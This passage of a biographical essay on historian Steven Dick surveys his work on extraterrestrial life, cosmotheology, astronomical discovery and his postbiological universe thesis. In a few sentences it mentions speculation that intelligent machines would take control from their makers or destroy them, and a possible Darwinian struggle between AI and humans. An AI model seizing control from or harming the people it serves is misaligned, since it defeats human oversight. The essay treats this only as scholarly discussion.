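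*The Biological Universe* was published in May 1996, and Dick believes it led to his invitation to Vice President Gore's meeting about the Martian meteorite on 11 December. He was the only historian there. Gore sat between the head of NASA and the government's budget director, who was included because a discovery might cost money. Gore asked Stephen Jay Gould for the smallest implication of the find, then asked Dick for the biggest. Dick answered that it could change our world view. He later looked for a transcript in the National Archives but found only photographs and some other documents, so the details depend largely on his memory.

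In June 1998 Dick served on the committee that drew up NASA's astrobiology roadmap, a plan for the field's research. He and the futurist Alvin Toffler took part in a group on astrobiology and society, which wanted the study of social effects to be one of the roadmap's principal goals. NASA gave it only a mention, and Dick thought this was probably because the agency wanted to keep the money for science. European astrobiologists later made the subject one of their society's founding principles.

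### Cosmotheology

A short section on theology in *The Biological Universe* led to another invitation for Dick. In the late 1990s the Templeton Foundation, which promotes dialogue between science and religion, gathered about 15 people at Sir John Templeton's home in the Bahamas. Among them were the biologist Richard Dawkins, the physicist Paul Davies and George Coyne, a priest who directed the Vatican Observatory. Dick edited the papers as *Many Worlds* (2000). Dawkins, who had repeatedly interrupted the speakers, was the only participant who did not contribute a paper.

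Dick's own paper introduced cosmotheology, a theology that starts from modern knowledge of the universe and does without the supernatural. Astronomers have shown that we are not at the physical centre of the universe, and we are probably not at its biological centre either. If millions of other planets have life, Dick asks, why should we be the centre of God's attention? He thinks people can have a spiritual life, and even a theology, without believing in anything beyond nature.

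Coyne joked that hell had a special place for people who did not believe in the supernatural. The joke had a serious point, because Christianity rests on the supernatural and a Christian could hardly regard what was left without it as theology. Dick's argument also has a gap. Many inhabited planets would count against the idea that God cares mainly about humans, but not against God's existence. Dick needs a separate philosophical assumption to rule out the supernatural. He seems to accept this, since he described his later essay for a 2018 collection by the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters as starting from religious naturalism.

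Coyne expected his own religion, Christianity, to adapt to the discovery of aliens, but with difficulty. It would have to rethink doctrines such as the incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus.

### What counts as a discovery?

Dick began thinking about discovery in 1995, as he was finishing *The Biological Universe*. In *Discovery and Classification in Astronomy* (2013), he argues that a discovery usually happens in stages rather than as a single event. Astronomers detect something, interpret it and finally understand it, and each stage has its own problems.

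The rings of Saturn fit this pattern well. Galileo detected them in 1610, but through his small telescope they looked like two bodies, one on each side of the planet. In 1659 Christiaan Huygens published the correct interpretation, that Saturn has a thin, flat ring. In 1859 James Clerk Maxwell showed that a solid ring would be unstable, so the rings must be made of a huge number of small bodies, each in its own orbit. It is hard to say who discovered the rings, since Galileo saw them first but did not know that they were rings.

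The last stage is the vaguest of the three. Astronomers still disagree about how old the rings are, so on a strict view their discovery is incomplete. Because Dick sees discovery as a long process, he also expects years of argument over signs of life elsewhere.

Astronomers who find a new object must also decide whether it belongs to a new class. Dick took part in the most famous dispute of this kind in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union met in Prague to vote on Pluto. He voted to call Pluto a dwarf planet and to count dwarf planets as a class of planet, alongside the rocky planets and the gas and ice giants. The first proposal passed but the second failed, so the union no longer classifies Pluto as a planet.

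*Classifying the Cosmos* (2019) sets out Dick's Three Kingdom System. The kingdoms are planets, stars and galaxies, which he divides into 82 classes of object. Astronomers already had separate systems for stars and for galaxies, but Dick describes his as the first comprehensive one. Omar Nasim, reviewing Dick's 2013 book in *Metascience*, called the scheme "a major contribution to the pedagogy of astronomy". It may well be most useful for teaching, since students could use an overview of the whole subject, while astronomers who study stars have little reason to replace a classification that works.

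### Reviews and honours

Reviewers welcomed the histories of the extraterrestrial life debate. Joseph Tatarewicz, in *Science*, wrote that few other areas of science had such reliable and readable accounts of their history. Karl Hufbauer, in *Isis*, praised Dick for "opening up fresh territory". Dick chose these extracts for his website, so they would be expected to be favourable. Bracewell, who had himself written a book about intelligent life in space, found *The Biological Universe* meticulous and even-handed. He found Dick's own assessments "unobtrusive", which is a compliment but could disappoint a reader who wants to know which side had the better case. Yee (2004), reviewing the shorter version, *Life on Other Worlds* (1998), thought it readable but "dry in places", and noted that it lacked full references.

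Scientists use Dick's work as a guide to their field's past. Sullivan and Baross (2007) cite him on how views of the cosmos have changed in the astrobiology textbook *Planets and Life*, although he also wrote a chapter for it. *What's in a name* (2020), a paper on the origin of the word "astrobiology", cites at least four of his works. These citations show that people find the books useful, but not whether they accept his idea of a biological world view.

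Dick lists these among his honours:

- 2002: John Lyman Book Award, from the North American Society for Oceanic History, for *Sky and Ocean Joined*
- 2004: Pendleton Prize of the Society for History in the Federal Government, for the same book
- 2006: LeRoy E. Doggett Prize of the American Astronomical Society, for a career that has significantly influenced the history of astronomy
- 2009: NASA Exceptional Service Medal, for service and leadership in NASA history
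- 2009: asteroid 6544 Stevendick, in the main belt
- 2012: Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), for his contributions to the history of astronomy and space science and his leadership at the observatory and NASA
- 2019: Fellow of the American Astronomical Society, for achievement and service to astronomy
- 2019: PROSE Award for cosmology and astronomy, from the Association of American Publishers, for *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact*

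Britannica chose *The Biological Universe* as one of its notable books of 1996. Dick lists no prize for it or for *Plurality of Worlds*, the two books that established his reputation.

### Since 2020

*Space, Time, and Aliens* (2020) collects Dick's articles, each with a new commentary, in about 800 pages. That year he told Phillips that he had more or less written all he had to say about astrobiology and did not want to repeat himself. He was thinking of writing a book, perhaps a novel, about the rocket pioneers of the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

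Dick has published less since then. In 2024 he contributed an introduction and a paper to a journal issue in honour of his friend David DeVorkin, a historian of astronomy. The biographical note with the introduction names the 2020 collection as his latest book. In November 2024 he lectured at the Linda Hall Library on the search for life and the different ways it might be discovered. Harvard's Galileo Project, which looks for physical evidence of alien technology, lists him among its researchers. This is less surprising given that he has long kept an open mind about the few UFO reports that nobody can explain, though he thinks the explanation is probably not extraterrestrial.

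## Why does he think most intelligence in the universe may be artificial?

After *The Biological Universe*, Dick decided that both sides of the debate about extraterrestrial life had overlooked how intelligence might change over time. If it arose elsewhere long before it arose here, it has had time to become something no longer biological. Dick (2003) proposed in *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* that we may live in a postbiological universe, one in which most intelligence has evolved from biological to artificial intelligence (AI). He published the paper while still at the Naval Observatory, and NASA reprinted it in 2009 as *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, a chapter of *Cosmos and Culture*.

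Dick acknowledged that others had raised the possibility before him. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued in a 1966 book that any society that builds highly intelligent machines must expect them to take control. One afternoon in 1971, scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI discussed whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it, as Charbonneau (2024) describes in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*. Dick's contribution was to connect the idea with the Drake equation and work out what it would mean for SETI.

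### Older civilisations

Dick's argument is about L, the last term of the Drake equation, which stands for the lifetime of a technological civilisation. SETI researchers used L mainly to estimate how many civilisations there might be. Dick pointed out that L also affects what they are like, since an older civilisation has had more time to change.

His first premise is that other civilisations could be billions of years old. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and he assumed that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within its first billion years or so. If intelligence then took about five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, it could have appeared some 7.5 billion years ago. Using other astronomers' methods, he got ages ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion years. The lowest figure is a median age for civilisations, not a maximum, but a lead of even a few thousand years would be enough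 for his argument.

The estimate's assumption that Earth's timetable is typical matters more. Some evidence suggests that Earth was not early. In 2006 Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, cited calculations that the median age of Earth-like planets in the galaxy is about 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion more than Earth's. Older civilisations therefore had time to develop, but the calculations don't show that any exist.

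Dick's second premise is that technological civilisations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer. We know of only one, our own, which has had radio for about a century. He thought that enough people would survive a nuclear war to rebuild, and that a comet or asteroid big enough to bring down civilisation might strike once every 300,000 years. A civilisation that could prevent such impacts, or had settled some of its people in space, might last for billions of years. He admitted that none of this was rigorous.

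AI itself might shorten L. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a paper in which the astronomer Michael Garrett considers whether advanced AI limits the lifetime of every technological civilisation. This would count against Dick's view only if the machines died out too, since the universe would still be postbiological if they destroyed their makers and survived.

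### The intelligence principle

The third premise is that cultural evolution is faster than biological evolution. Dick noted that the human brain has not changed in size or structure for about 100,000 years, while culture has changed enormously. A civilisation could therefore be very different from ours without being millions of years ahead.

To say how it would differ, Dick needed a theory of cultural evolution, and he admitted that none was widely accepted. He reviewed several attempts to apply Darwin's ideas to culture, including Richard Dawkins's proposal that ideas spread and compete as genes do. He concluded that even a good theory would probably not predict our own future, let alone anyone else's.

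He therefore extrapolated from current trends, using what he called the intelligence principle. It holds that cultures change mainly because societies try to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence. In Dick's words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He reasoned that knowledge gives people and societies a competitive advantage, and he thought greater intelligence had allowed *Homo sapiens* to displace other human species.

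Dick thought AI was the most promising way to raise intelligence. Genetic engineering has to work within the structure of the human brain. A machine could build better versions of itself and pass on all its knowledge, whereas people have to teach each generation afresh. Dick assumed that machines can equal or surpass human intelligence, and relied heavily on enthusiasts such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He considered the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who wanted governments to regulate biotechnology to protect human nature, but replied that such objections might lose their force in the long run.

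Dick divided the history of a civilisation into three stages, counting from the start of its electronic computer age:

| Lifetime (L) | Stage | Prospects for SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Radio contact possible, but civilisations scarce |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Mixture of biology and machine | A mixture of methods |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct radio contact unlikely |

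The boundaries are round numbers, and the only argument for them is that designing, building and launching intelligent machines might take a few hundred years.

### Is only one civilisation in a million biological?

Dick concluded that biological civilisations are one in a million. He assumed that a civilisation spends about 1,000 years as flesh and blood and lasts a billion years in all, so

biological share = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = one in a million.

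Dick's argument that most intelligence may be artificial depends heavily on civilisations lasting a billion years. If they last 10,000 years, one in ten is biological. If they all collapse within a few centuries, none are postbiological.

But Dick's argument holds even if few civilisations survive. Suppose that 99 out of 100 die after 1,000 years and the other one lasts a billion. If new civilisations appear at a steady rate and there has been enough time for the old ones to accumulate, only about one in 10,000 of those alive at any moment will be biological. Postbiological civilisations would still be the majority if just over one in a million lasted that long.

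The estimate is much more sensitive to exceptions to the intelligence principle. If one long-lived civilisation in a hundred chose to stay biological, the biological share would be about 10,000 times Dick's figure of one in a million. Exceptions on that scale would invalidate his figure but not his broader claim that most intelligence may be artificial.

### Where to look, and for what

Machines that could repair themselves and withstand vacuum and radiation would not need a planet. Dick therefore argued that SETI should look beyond Earth-like planets and Sun-like stars. He also thought that postbiological civilisations would have little interest in talking to beings as primitive as us, so we might have to intercept messages between them. They might prefer receiving signals to sending them, so it would be worth working out how to write to a machine. They might also be studying us from nearby.

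These predictions are weaker than the main argument. A machine that wanted more knowledge could ignore us, watch us or question us. Dick conceded that nobody knows what would motivate such a civilisation, and that its mind might be too different from ours for us to communicate with it.

Dick did not want to abandon radio searches. In a *New Scientist* article, *Don't expect ET to be like us* (2008), he said that astronomers had searched only a tiny part of the galaxy, over a limited range of frequencies. He complained that they expected aliens to be older than us but looked for creatures much like us. He had made the same case in *The Postbiological Universe* (2006), the first Billingham Cutting Edge Lecture. In its abstract, he invited SETI researchers, social scientists and AI experts to examine the idea's strengths and weaknesses.

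Dick told Phillips that SETI scientists had mostly ignored him. He supposed they did not see what they could do differently with a radio telescope, and that their subject already seemed strange enough to outsiders.

Ćirković and Bradbury did have a suggestion. They adopted the intelligence principle and asked what would limit a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible. One answer is heat, because physics sets a maximum to the information that a computer can process with a given amount of energy:

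maximum number of bits = E ÷ (kT ln 2)

Here E is the energy, T the temperature in kelvins and k Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature doubles the amount of computing possible with the same energy. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expected advanced civilisations to move towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy, though not so far out that they ran short of matter. On this view, searches may have failed partly because astronomers were looking in the wrong place.

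In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical swarms of computers powered by the matter that falls into giant black holes. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* that such minds would seek the largest energy source available, which is at the centre of a galaxy rather than at its edge. A hot, compact swarm would use more energy for each calculation than a cold one but do more calculations per kilogram of machinery. The intelligence principle does not determine whether to look at the edge of a galaxy or the centre, because that depends on whether the machines are short of energy or of material and time.

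Dick is one of the paper's twelve authors. Another is Sara Seager, who at the 2013 hearing had distanced her field from the search for aliens. The paper restates Dick's argument and cites a forthcoming chapter in which he extends the idea that genes and culture evolve together to include algorithms.

The paper also describes how astronomers could search for a Dyson Mind, which would have to get rid of heat, most likely as infrared light. If a swarm caught a tenth of the light from around a bright black hole of ten million solar masses, it could glow about as strongly in the infrared as the dust that normally surrounds such an object. To tell them apart, astronomers could look for a smoother spectrum than dust produces. Curtis and colleagues recommend searching existing data for such oddities, including data from the James Webb Space Telescope. But the workshop assumed from the start that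 such minds were possible, so the paper is not evidence that they exist.

### Objections

Ted Peters, the Lutheran theologian who included Dick's essay in his 2018 collection, had already criticised the search for machine intelligence in space. Peters (2016), in *Outer space and cyber space*, found four assumptions behind it, all of them weak:

- Life on Earth will evolve towards postbiological intelligence.
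- Older civilisations will have more advanced science and technology.
- Superintelligence, uploaded brains and minds without bodies belong together.
- A drive towards greater intelligence guides evolution.

Peters put most weight on the last, saying that evolutionary biologists do not believe evolution has any such internal direction.

Peters did not cite Dick in the article, but Dick's paper contains a partial reply. The intelligence principle is about culture, where people can set and pursue goals, so engineers can aim at intelligence even if natural selection does not. Dick also said that he assumed no more than other SETI researchers about how often intelligence evolves. If biologists' doubts about that are right, there may be very few civilisations, but this would not show that the old ones had stayed biological.

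The objection still somewhat weakens Dick's claim that intelligence is the strongest driving force of culture. Societies also pursue wealth, power and religion, sometimes at the expense of knowledge. When Phillips raised the state of public debate in 2020, Dick said he was surprised by how many Americans did not care about facts, but that his principle worked over thousands or millions of years. That may be right, but then almost nothing we observe in a human lifetime could count against the principle.

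Dick acknowledged that the argument in his 2008 article assumes that intelligence drives culture, that machines can match human minds and that cultural evolution makes progress in the long run. He thought its main weakness might be that it was too closely tied to the early computer age, and so not bold enough. Lowell's Martian canals show the danger of imagining aliens in terms of current technology, since he saw them when people on Earth were digging great canals. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) suggests that non-biological intelligence may have arisen elsewhere as it has on Earth, but concludes that most ideas about aliens reflect human fears and values.

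Dick's confidence has varied. In 2003 he called a postbiological universe a real possibility, perhaps a probability. In *New Scientist* he said that it "seems inevitable". *Astrobiology Chair Steven Dick Discusses Research, Tenure at the Library* (Steinhauer, 2014), an interview from the end of his year at the Library of Congress, quotes him as saying that "maybe biological life is just a passing phase". In 2020 he said only that it might have happened and that we ought to think about it. The cautious versions fit his argument better, since he has only one civilisation to extrapolate from.

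### Artificial intelligence on Earth

Dick has said much less about AI on Earth than about AI in space. In 2003 he wrote that any society with the chance to increase its intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". He also said that immortal machines would have a capacity for "great good or evil" far beyond that of biological beings, and that how they used it would depend on their values. A society that builds such machines to avoid the peril of not doing so may therefore be endangered by the machines themselves. Dick quoted MacGowan and Ordway's proposal to keep machines less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or wipe their memories regularly, but he offered no remedy of his own.

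He returned to the subject with Phillips in 2020, saying that if AI became much more intelligent than people, the two might end up in a Darwinian struggle. He was not calling that outcome good or bad, and he did not want the intelligence principle read as support for eugenics. He doubted Kurzweil's prediction that the transition would come within a generation. His 2003 paper had likewise allowed up to 1,000 years for it.

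AI has advanced quickly since 2020, so his doubt about Kurzweil's timetable looks less safe now. But Kurzweil also expected people to upload their minds to computers, and better AI alone does not make that possible.

Progress in AI on Earth bears on only part of Dick's argument. His assumption that machines can match human intelligence gains support as they come to do more kinds of mental work as well as people. If they also help to design their successors, cultural evolution could become even faster, which would strengthen his third premise. But progress here is not evidence of how old other civilisations are or how long they last, which Dick would need to know to extend his conclusion from Earth to the universe.
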